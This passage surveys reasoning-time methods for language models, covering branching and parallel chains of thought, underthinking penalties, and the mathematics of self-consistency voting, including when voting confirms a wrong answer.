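Asking a model to consider alternatives does not always make its choices more varied. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), agents running GPT-4.1 had to choose a method for a scientific data analysis. They consistently picked the same method even when the prompt encouraged them to explore different ideas and pick the most unusual one. Adding a hint about machine learning, which gave the model something specific to work with, led to a much wider range of choices.

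A truncation probe can show whether a list of hypotheses affects the model's answer. If the forced answers before and after the list agree on nearly every question, including those the model gets wrong, the list probably has little effect. The content of the list also matters. On the car wash question, comparing walking and driving only by speed and effort would not help, because the comparison leaves out the result of each option.

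### Sampling first steps and keeping the best

Sampling openings separately prevents one idea from influencing the next, but finishing all of them takes a lot of compute. If the quality of an opening predicts the quality of its answer, a system can drop the weak openings early.

Liao and colleagues tested this prediction on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. They sampled 64 chains of thought per problem from two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and excluded problems that a model always or never solved. They treated everything up to the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and made the model answer from that step alone. In the 7-billion-parameter model, chains whose first step gave a wrong answer reached the correct final answer about 40 percentage points less often than the others. The gap was 43 points on the hardest third of the difficulty scale and 33 on the easiest,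 so differences in problem difficulty do not fully explain it. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

Researchers tested whether the first step causes the error. They took the final write-up of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and put the rest at the start of the reasoning. In a second version, they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. This lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% and the larger model's from 71.4% to 37.0%. The inserted text was an almost complete solution with a wrong result, which is probably more persuasive than an ordinary bad start.

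More natural mistakes did less damage. The researchers collected 53 hard questions, each with a flawed first step from which two smaller models had failed to recover. When given the flawed step, most of the eight models tested scored between 3.7 and 11.4 points lower than when given only the question. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. Stronger models may therefore need less protection from a bad first step.

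The selection method works as follows:

1. The model writes the first 512 tokens of 64 chains.
2. A reward model, trained to score steps in mathematical solutions, rates each opening.
3. The model finishes the 16 chains with the best ratings and abandons the other 48.
4. The 16 finished chains vote on the answer.

For the smallest model on AIME 2024, generating 64 full chains took 781,000 tokens per question, or about 12,200 per chain. Finishing only 16 chains and abandoning the other 48 after their openings takes 220,000 tokens, with 195,000 for the full chains and 25,000 for the abandoned openings. Across four models and four sets of questions, this kind of selection reduced token use by a little over 70%, and average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.1 points.

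Selection may not account for all of the saving. Sixteen chains without any selection would use slightly less compute and might do nearly as well as 64. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *OPE* that voting among chains from a similar model stopped improving results after about 20 chains. Openings of 256 tokens gave worse results than openings of 512, probably because the shorter ones contained too little reasoning to judge.

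In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) question whether the start is the right place to branch. Their method generates a single opening of up to 2,048 tokens without randomness and finds the token at which the model's confidence was lowest. It then samples 32 continuations from that point and takes a vote. Across three models and three sets of questions, this used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than sampling 32 chains from scratch. Accuracy changed by between −4.8 and +4.0 points, with no consistent direction.

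When the researchers sorted the questions by where the branching happened, later forks often gave substantially better results than chains from scratch. On AIME 2025, this was true of all forks after the first fifth of the opening. This is surprising if the opening decides the outcome, because all 32 continuations share the same one. However, each question had only one fork, so the early and late groups contained different questions, and the late group may have been easier. In another comparison, on AIME 2024, branching at the most confident token gave 86.0% accuracy, the same as branching at the least confident one.

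The experiment shows that a shared opening is often harmless for these models and saves tokens. It does not show that late branching is better, and late branching offers no protection when the shared opening is wrong.

### Training a model to reason along several paths

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) trained models to write several separate chains of reasoning and then combine them. They first tested how well an existing 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model recovers from a bad start.

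The researchers had the model attempt problems from AIME 2024 and collected attempts that ended in a wrong answer. They cut these off after 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens, had the model continue from each cut 16 times, and measured how often it reached the correct answer. Accuracy fell as the flawed opening got longer, an effect they call "tunnel vision". They did not report the same test with openings from successful attempts, which would show how much of the decline comes from the errors themselves.

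ParaThinker keeps the reasoning paths separate until the end. Each path begins with its own numbered marker, which the model learns to associate with a different line of reasoning. While writing a path, the model can use only the question and that path's own text. All paths stop as soon as the first one finishes. With eight paths, this gave 48.1% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 42.5% when the system waited for either half or all of them to finish. The researchers think that keeping the paths equal in length prevents any one from dominating.

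In the merging stage, the model writes its final answer with access to the question and every path. It reuses the internal results already computed for them, so it does not process the text again. ParaThinker adds a learned vector to each path's internal representation to identify it, because the tenth token of every path has the same position number, which makes the paths hard to tell apart. Numbering all the tokens consecutively would give the earlier paths less weight, because they would be further from the answer. Without the learned vectors, accuracy with eight paths fell to 46.7%.

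The researchers trained the models on 6,200 problems with up to six solutions each. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, with each path limited to 16,000 tokens.

| Paths | 1.5 billion parameters: vote | 1.5 billion: ParaThinker | 7 billion: vote | 7 billion: ParaThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.3% | 54.9% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| 4 | 55.4% | 59.9% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
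| 8 | 60.4% | 63.2% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

With eight paths, ParaThinker beats the best single-chain result by 12.3 points for the smaller model and 7.5 for the larger. Its lead over voting averages 4.3 and 2.0 points, but this average is inflated because it includes votes between two chains, which cannot settle a disagreement and so do no better than a single chain. At eight paths, the lead over voting is only 2.8 and 0.6 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from making separate attempts, which requires no special training.

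Learned merging can still combine essays or programs, where there is no short answer to count, although Wen and colleagues did not test this. It also needs the right setup. When they simply pasted eight finished paths into the smaller model's input and asked for a summary, average accuracy was 35.7%, well below the 49.2% of a single chain.

More paths help less if they repeat each other. Guo and colleagues sampled 256 chains per question on a hard mathematics competition. The chance that at least one chain was right kept rising with the number of chains, while the vote stopped improving after about 20. They attribute this to saturation, and describe it with a formula for the information that the paths P₁ to P_N contain about the right answer Y to question Q:

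I(P₁, …, P_N; Y | Q) = Σ I(P_i; Y | Q, P₁, …, P_{i−1})

Each term measures what one path adds to the paths before it, and redundant paths add almost nothing. The formula is useful only if we treat Y, the right answer, as uncertain for the model. Guo and colleagues instead treat it as fixed by the question, which makes every term zero. Their data also suggest that voting is as much a problem as the paths, since later paths kept producing new right answers.

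The OPE method has the model write four short outlines in one go, each with a different strategy, and then one full path for each outline. Training alternates between improving the outlines and improving the paths. After the initial training on examples, voting over outlined paths scored 29.1% on average, slightly below the 30.4% for ordinary paths. After reinforcement learning, voting over outlined paths scored 40.5%, compared with 36.6% for ordinary paths from a model trained for the same number of steps.

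About three of the four points of this gain could come from better individual paths rather than from diversity, because a single randomly chosen path also improved, from 35.5% to 38.5%. This fits the reward Guo and colleagues used for the outlines, which was the average accuracy of the resulting paths, with no bonus for being different. There is also some evidence of wider exploration. In 256 samples, the model gave 27.6 distinct answers per question with outlines and 23.5 without.

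ParaThinker and OPE always branch at the start. In *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model's own output determines when it branches. The model writes normally until it produces a marker that opens several paths, then summarizes them and continues. The researchers taught this format to a 4-billion-parameter model on easy problems, then applied reinforcement learning on harder ones. The model averaged 48.9% on four problem sets, compared with 45.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

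During training, the model branched later and later in its responses. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploring solutions to checking an answer it had already found. Such checking can be worthwhile, but it comes too late to prevent premature commitment. Rewarding the model for branching did not solve the problem. In another version of the model, a reward that depended on branching raised the share of responses that used it from 13.6% to 80.3%, but accuracy on one competition fell from 69.7% to 59.4%.

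Branching may be more valuable during training than afterwards. In one experiment, researchers encouraged branching for 200 training steps and then rewarded only accuracy. The model branched less and less, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to a peak of 25.6%, a reported 42.9% relative improvement over the baseline. The test has only 30 problems and the peak score is partly luck, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

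Parallel thinking has also reached commercial models. According to Zheng and colleagues, Google credited it in part for Gemini's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which an advanced version achieved with a mode called Deep Think. This does not show how much the parallel paths contributed or how the system combined them. The controlled comparisons above used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the gains may not carry over to much larger ones.

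### Dropping good ideas too soon

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by moving from one idea to the next without finishing any. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. They studied early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, and used another model to divide each response into lines of thought. On AIME 2024, wrong responses were on average 225% longer than right ones and switched between thoughts 418% more often. *SmartSwitch* (2025) later also reported more underthinking on harder problems and in wrong answers.

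Wang and colleagues tested whether models switch thoughts frequently because they don't know how to solve the problem. They showed each thought to two other models, along with the correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought judged promising. In one example, the model had a promising first thought after 411 tokens, but abandoned it and wrote about 7,270 more without solving the problem.

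The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test may detect promising ideas in many responses that have none. In a check on 55 incorrect thoughts, 18% passed the test. If such errors were independent, a response with ten incorrect thoughts would have an 87% chance of at least one passing.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence by intervening directly. They subtracted 3 from the model's scores for words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. At temperature 1, this divides the odds of such a word by about 20. The model can still change direction, but is less likely to do so early in a thought.

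| Model and questions | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hard MATH-500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% |

All five results improved, though most only slightly. The gains were not proportional to the reduction in switching. For QwQ on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose most, the number of switching words fell only from 16.1 to 13.9 per response. On GPQA Diamond, it fell from 21.1 to 7.3, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea did not help, and its accuracy was 72.4%.

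The penalty for switching ideas within a chain also improved voting across chains, raising accuracy on AIME 2024 from 44.6% to 53.9% in a vote among 16 samples from QwQ. Combining the two methods gives each idea a chance to develop without making the answer depend on a single one.

Generating several hypotheses at the start requires a large enough token budget. When Wen and colleagues limited the smaller ParaThinker model to 8,000 tokens in total on AIME 2024, eight paths scored 7.9%, while a single chain from the original model scored 23.5%. At 16,000 tokens, the single chain still scored higher, with 26.1% against 22.3%. Eight paths scored higher at 32,000 tokens, with 35.0% against 28.3%, and at 128,000 they reached 48.1% while the single chain scored 27.4%.

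## Sampling several chains of reasoning and voting

Several of the methods above finish with a vote among chains of thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed the basic version, self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It replaces greedy decoding, which produces a single chain and depends on that chain being right.

In one example from the self-consistency paper, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, as if the second stop were at the end of the trip. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes.

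The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt N times at a temperature above zero, writing a new chain of thought each time.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response. Wang and colleagues used examples ending in "The answer is" to get the model to do the same, and on arithmetic problems they took the first number after that phrase.
3. The program converts equivalent answers to one form, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.
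4. It counts the answers and returns the most common one.
5. If there is a tie, it chooses at random or by a fixed rule.

How answers are extracted and counted can change the result. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) counts no vote for responses without a usable answer. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) compares answers as raw text, so a correct answer written in two ways could split its votes and lose.

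Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and compared the vote with greedy decoding. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and CSQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | CSQA, greedy | CSQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 57.9% | 63.1% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 79.0% | 80.7% |
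| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 81.5% |

The leading models have almost no room left for gains like these on GSM8K. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that these models already scored about 95% by early 2025, and that at least 5% of the questions were faulty. Small models can still benefit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested open models with at most 8 billion parameters in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. They report that voting raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.8% on GSM8K and from 46.9% to 51.3% on harder competition problems.

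### When more samples help

For a single problem, the effect of voting depends on which answer the model is most likely to give. Each chain is a random draw, so as the number of chains grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. The most probable answer eventually wins almost every time, whether or not it is correct. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, express this as a difference:

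d = probability of the most likely wrong answer − probability of the correct answer

With enough samples, the vote will settle on the model's most likely final answer, whether or not it is correct. The correct answer can win without a majority. As *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out, 20% of the votes can be enough if the wrong answers all differ from one another.

Suppose that a model gets two problems right in 40% of its samples. On one problem, its errors fall on three wrong answers with 20% each, so d is −0.2. On the other, every error gives the same wrong answer, which therefore has 60%, and d is +0.2. With ties broken at random, voting has these effects:

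| Samples | Accuracy, three wrong answers at 20% each | Accuracy, one wrong answer at 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% |
| 25 | 79.9% | 15.4% | 47.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

When there are only two answers and N is odd, the vote is right if more than half of the samples are right. If p is the probability that one sample is right, this happens with probability

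P = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over k from (N+1)/2 to N

For p = 0.4 and five samples, the three terms are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which add up to 0.317.

Voting would solve half of the problems and make the model reliably wrong on the other half, but a developer who looked only at the average would see a modest benefit.

An average can also rise and then fall. Take a set of questions with two possible answers each. On 60% of the questions the model is right in 90% of its samples, and on the rest it is right in 45%. Average accuracy is 72.0% with one sample, 75.3% with three, 75.8% with five and 75.5% with seven, and it eventually falls to 60%. The easy questions gain nearly everything they can from the first few votes. The hard ones are close to an even split, so they go on getting worse for much longer. For mixtures like this, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of samples:

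K* = 2 log[a(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Here a is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a sample is correct on an easy and a hard question, respectively. The example gives 4.9 samples, or five in practice.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a similar split in real data. gpt-oss-120b repeatedly judged whether coding agents' work met set criteria. On the 80.2% of criteria where it was usually right, its accuracy reached 99.6% with seven votes. On the rest, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. The zero is automatic because the researchers had sorted the criteria using the same nine runs, so the figures are more an illustration of the arithmetic of voting than a test of it.

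Voting can correct a premature commitment that affects some of the chains, but not one that affects most of them. On the car wash question, a vote among many runs of Qwen3-8B would almost always return the wrong answer, and adding more samples would make that result even more likely.

### Effective votes

Researchers often describe repeated errors with a number of effective votes. If N votes have an average pairwise correlation of r, the number is

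N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Nitarach gives the example of eight votes with a correlation of r = 0.3, which amount to 8/3.1, or about 2.6, effective votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of votes would amount to only 1/r, or about 3.3, effective votes.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each vote scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and each score has variance v, the average of N independent scores has variance v/N. If each pair of scores has correlation r, the average has variance v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, the same as for N_eff independent scores.

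The correlation is easy to misunderstand. Once the problem is fixed, separately sampled chains are independent, because each one is a new draw from the same probabilities. One chain's mistake does not make the next chain more likely to go wrong. The correlation appears when a tester pools problems of different difficulty. If one chain gets a problem right, the problem is probably easy, and another chain will probably get it right too. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, gives the exact relation:

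r = Var(q) / (m(1 − m))

q is the model's chance of a correct sample on a given problem, and m is the average of q over all problems. If q is the same for every problem, r is 0. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, r is 1 and voting changes nothing. The independence itself fails only if the samples affect one another, for example because the model reads its earlier answers.

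The number of effective votes describes how much the share of correct votes varies, not how accurate the vote is. In the example with two problems, q is 0.4 for both, so r is 0 and 25 samples count as 25 effective votes. Yet on one of the problems, the accuracy of the vote approaches 0% as samples are added. The correlation depends only on whether each answer is right, so it is the same whether the wrong answers are scattered or identical.

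Even when there are only two possible answers, the accuracy of a vote can vary widely for the same single-sample accuracy and correlation. By Liu's formulas, if one sample is right 75% of the time and r is 0.3, a vote among three samples is right between 75.7% and 83.5% of the time. With unlimited votes, the range is 52.6% to 100%. Within each range, the number of effective votes is the same. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) constructs five sets of questions on which one sample is right 75% of the time. As the number of votes grows, accuracy stays flat in one set, falls in another, rises in a third and changes direction in the remaining two.

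A more useful check is to sample each question in a test set twice and compare the results with the known answers. For questions with two possible answers, a majority vote over three samples must be more accurate on average than a single sample if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The test set has to be large enough to estimate the shares of both kinds of pair well.

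### Choosing the number of samples and the temperature

Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gave most of the benefit in their experiments. The reason lies in the gap between the two most likely answers. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates that identifying the more likely one with 95% confidence takes up to about

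4 / (p₁ − p₂)²

samples. That is 16 samples for a gap of 50 percentage points, 100 for a gap of 20 and 1,600 for a gap of 5. The vote therefore settles quickly on problems with a clear favorite, and later samples mostly affect the close ones.

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a guarantee that covers all the rival answers:

P(the vote returns the most likely answer) ≥ 1 − Σ exp(−N(√p₁ − √p_k)²)

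The sum runs over the other answers. For the problem with three wrong answers at 20% each, 100 samples guarantee at least a 90% chance that the vote picks the most likely answer. Neither formula shows whether that answer is correct.

With two possible answers and random tie-breaking, a fourth vote does not improve accuracy over three, so an odd number is the better choice. A system can also stop sampling early. Nitarach's program canceled the remaining attempts once four of the eight agreed, since in a plain count the others could at most produce a tie.

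More samples can also reduce accuracy when they share a fixed amount of time. In AIMO 3, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31.0 problems with eight attempts per problem, but only 26 in a single run with 32. Each of the 32 attempts had less time, and the share of correct attempts fell from 61% to 52%.

Voting can correct little when a model is nearly always right. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on a set of competition problems with one chain, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. A smaller Gemini model's accuracy declined slightly after 15 chains, which Loo takes as evidence that extra chains add noise. However, a second model chose the answers in this experiment, and its mistakes could explain the decline. If so, the decline is weak evidence about choosing answers by counting votes.

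Raising the temperature makes the chains differ more, but each one tends to be less accurate. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, measured this with Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K. Greedy decoding scored 85.7%. A randomly chosen sample at temperature 0.6 scored only 82.9%, but a vote among eight such samples scored 90.4%.

More variety among the sampled answers improves a vote only if it makes the correct answer the most common one or widens its lead. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts voting with a system that can identify a correct solution. Such a system benefits whenever the added variety produces even one correct solution, while a vote may get worse because the correct answer is no longer the most common.

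The exact temperature seems to matter little within a moderate range. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, and found similar results with other settings. In Nitarach's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a single run at 0.8 solved 40 problems and a single run at 1.2 solved 37, both well within the range of the runs at 1.0.

A system can also give some votes more weight. If a perfect judge doubled the weight of every correct answer, a problem where 60% of chains reach the same wrong answer and 40% reach the correct one would come out right with enough samples, because the correct 40% would count as 80. Real confidence scores help only if the model is more confident when it is right. Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM-540B's votes by the probability of each chain, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as the 74.4% from a plain count. The model had given its chains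 similar probabilities, whether they were right or wrong.

### Answers that cannot be counted

Majority voting fails when no two responses match exactly, as with essays, summaries and most programs. For programs, one solution is to run them all on the same inputs and vote on the outputs.

Universal self-consistency works for any text. The system puts all the responses into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. Chen and colleagues found that, with eight responses, this was almost as good as counting answers where counting was possible. PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K with this method and 90.4% with counting. On a test of whether free-text answers are truthful, it scored 67.7% with this method and 62.1% with greedy decoding, although another model did the scoring.

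The method depends on the model reading and comparing long texts correctly. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of responses rose from 8 to 16, and the model's selections matched the vote count less often. The researchers suggest that it struggled with the longer input and with counting. Changing the order of the responses made little difference.

A model can also merge the responses into a new answer, as ParaThinker does after special training. The new answer can be one that none of the samples contains, but the model sees the earlier answers in its input, and they can influence the result. Farmanfarmaian tested merging without special training, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 60 competition problems. The model received four candidate solutions, each cut off at its first answer. For comparison, it also solved each problem again without seeing the candidates.

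| Correct candidates | Merging | Solving again | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When just one of the four candidates was correct, merging did far better than voting, which could succeed only if all four answers differed and the tie-break favored the right one. When two or more were correct, voting scored higher without generating any more text, though the difference in scores could be due to chance.

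When all the candidates were wrong, merging did worse than solving the problem again. This looks like premature commitment to the candidates' answers. The merging model wrote an average of 1,737 tokens, compared with 8,310 for a new solution. On AIME 2025 problems, 84.5% of its wrong answers matched a candidate's. Even when the model hadn't seen the candidates, 37.1% of its wrong answers matched one of theirs.

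But the wrong answers may not be the main cause. Candidate solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16.4 points, and hiding the stated final answers did not measurably improve it. The longer input or the instruction to merge may have led the model to reason less. The comparison also rests on one small model and only about 20 problems where the two methods differed.

In deployment, the number of correct candidates is unknown. Ma and Zhang's results give a rough idea of how often voting misses a correct answer and how often no sample is correct. They sampled three open reasoning models 16 times on each of 150 competition problems. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. In about 9% of cases, a better way of choosing among the samples could have found the correct answer. In another 12%, no sample was correct. *The Majority is not always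 right* (2025) addresses both problems by using reinforcement learning to train a model that reads the sampled solutions and writes a final one.

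## When the vote confirms a wrong answer

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only strengthen the agreement on it, and this agreement may reassure a user who doesn't know the right answer. The damage depends on how often this happens and on whether the samples show any sign of the error.

### How often voting lowers accuracy

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions. Two small models without a thinking mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times. A vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

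Total accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Fewer questions gained accuracy than lost it, but the average gain was larger than the average loss. The largest gains were 66 and 70 percentage points, and the largest losses were 47 and 46.

The high share of harmed questions mostly reflects how hard the test was for these models. Suppose a model gets a question right in 10% of its samples. The vote will almost always be wrong, so the question counts as harmed, but a single sample would also have been wrong 90% of the time. The share of harmed questions is therefore close to the share on which the vote is wrong, which was 63.1% for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama. Llama was barely better than random guessing, which would score 25%. A model that gets most of the questions right should have a much lower share of harmed questions.

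Knowing when to vote could still improve scores. If a system could choose the best number of votes for each question, Qwen would score 48.6% and Llama 44.0%. These figures are somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to measure the result. Correcting for this, the possible improvement over a single sample is probably 10 to 14 points.

### What reasoning does to wrong answers

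Bahuguna's budget was too small to test reasoning models properly. Althoubi (2026) did so with open models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B answered questions from five benchmarks with thinking on and off, so the weights were identical in both conditions. Including four other models, the study covers 1,171 questions, with eight samples per model and question and 74,944 samples in total.

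Scattered wrong answers are easier to outvote than identical ones, so Althoubi uses a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same question are identical:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples for the question, and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. Suppose that six of eight samples are wrong, with four answering 12, one answering 15 and one answering 20. Then C = (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4, and the two correct samples lose to the four that answered 12. If all six wrong answers were different, C would be 0 and the two correct samples would win. If all six were the same, C would be 1.

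The table shows the average index for each benchmark and model, along with the share of questions on which at most three of the eight samples were right.

| Benchmark and model | Collision index, thinking off | Collision index, thinking on | Questions with at most 3 of 8 right, thinking off | Questions with at most 3 of 8 right, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
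| MATH-500, 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

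The index rose in all ten comparisons, and this consistency is the main evidence, since several of the individual differences could be due to chance. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because they come from two related models and the same questions.

With thinking on, the models made mistakes on fewer and harder questions, which could have raised the index by itself. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that produced at least two wrong answers both with and without thinking. The index still rose in all nine cases with enough questions, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 in the original comparison.

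Thinking may lead more chains to the same mistake. Or it may remove scattered arithmetic slips and leave errors that come from misunderstanding the question, which would raise the index without making any single mistake more likely. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but in both cases the remaining wrong answers are harder to outvote. Althoubi also reports that thinking reduced the number of distinct answers by 35% to 57% on open-ended questions. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to make different ones.

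On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed about 25% of errors in both the four reasoning models and the other four. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct.

The last two columns of the table help explain why concentrated errors do so little harm overall. When most samples are right, it hardly matters whether the wrong ones agree, and the vote got such questions wrong at most 0.2% of the time. The distribution of errors matters mainly when correct samples are in the minority. Thinking reduced the average share of questions like that from 36.9% to 13.6%. Those shares include questions with no correct samples, which no vote can get right.

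On questions where some but fewer than half of the samples were correct, the vote selected the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This gap would be expected if reasoning models' errors were more concentrated on the same wrong answer, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

### Why agreement is a weak warning

Sometimes a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions for Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore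 make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

Tan and colleagues then tested methods for detecting errors. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups, scored 0.88 on varying errors by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The low score follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, since there is no disagreement to measure. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states did better, but its score also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79.

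On hard questions, a model's samples often agree strongly on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's 50 samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of them.

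The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed model versions, and gpt-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did but were no more accurate. A small test of newer Claude models had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. That figure is rough because it comes from only 48 questions with ten samples each.

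On multiple-choice questions, samples may agree partly because of an option's position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options of the 48 questions twice and drew 50 samples for each order. The majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

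Shuffling lowered gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, but the margins of error overlap. A fixed preference for certain letters would not explain the drop, because the right answers were evenly spread over the four letters before the shuffle. The unstable choices are therefore better evidence of position effects than the lower score. A system that votes on multiple-choice questions can reshuffle the options for each sample so that a preference for one position does not produce a majority.

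Agreement is still useful on a mixed set of questions, where high agreement often means the question is easy. In Althoubi's Qwen3 runs, agreement had an AUROC between about 0.8 and 0.96. On average, combining it with five other signals brought no improvement on benchmarks not used to fit the combination.

Bahuguna tested using agreement among a few samples to decide whether to take a larger vote. The system first drew eight samples. If at least 75% agreed, it returned their answer. Otherwise, it took a vote among 64 samples. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always using 64 votes, and it used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama.

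Bahuguna doesn't explain why the rule failed to improve accuracy, but its design accounts for much of the failure. If eight samples largely agree, 64 will usually produce the same answer, and if they don't, the system takes the full vote anyway, so the rule could hardly score differently from the full vote. To do better, it would have to detect when the most common answer is wrong, and agreement gives little help with that. When at least 75% of all samples agreed, the majority answer was right on 52.5% of questions for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Llama did slightly better, at 30.4%, when fewer than half agreed.

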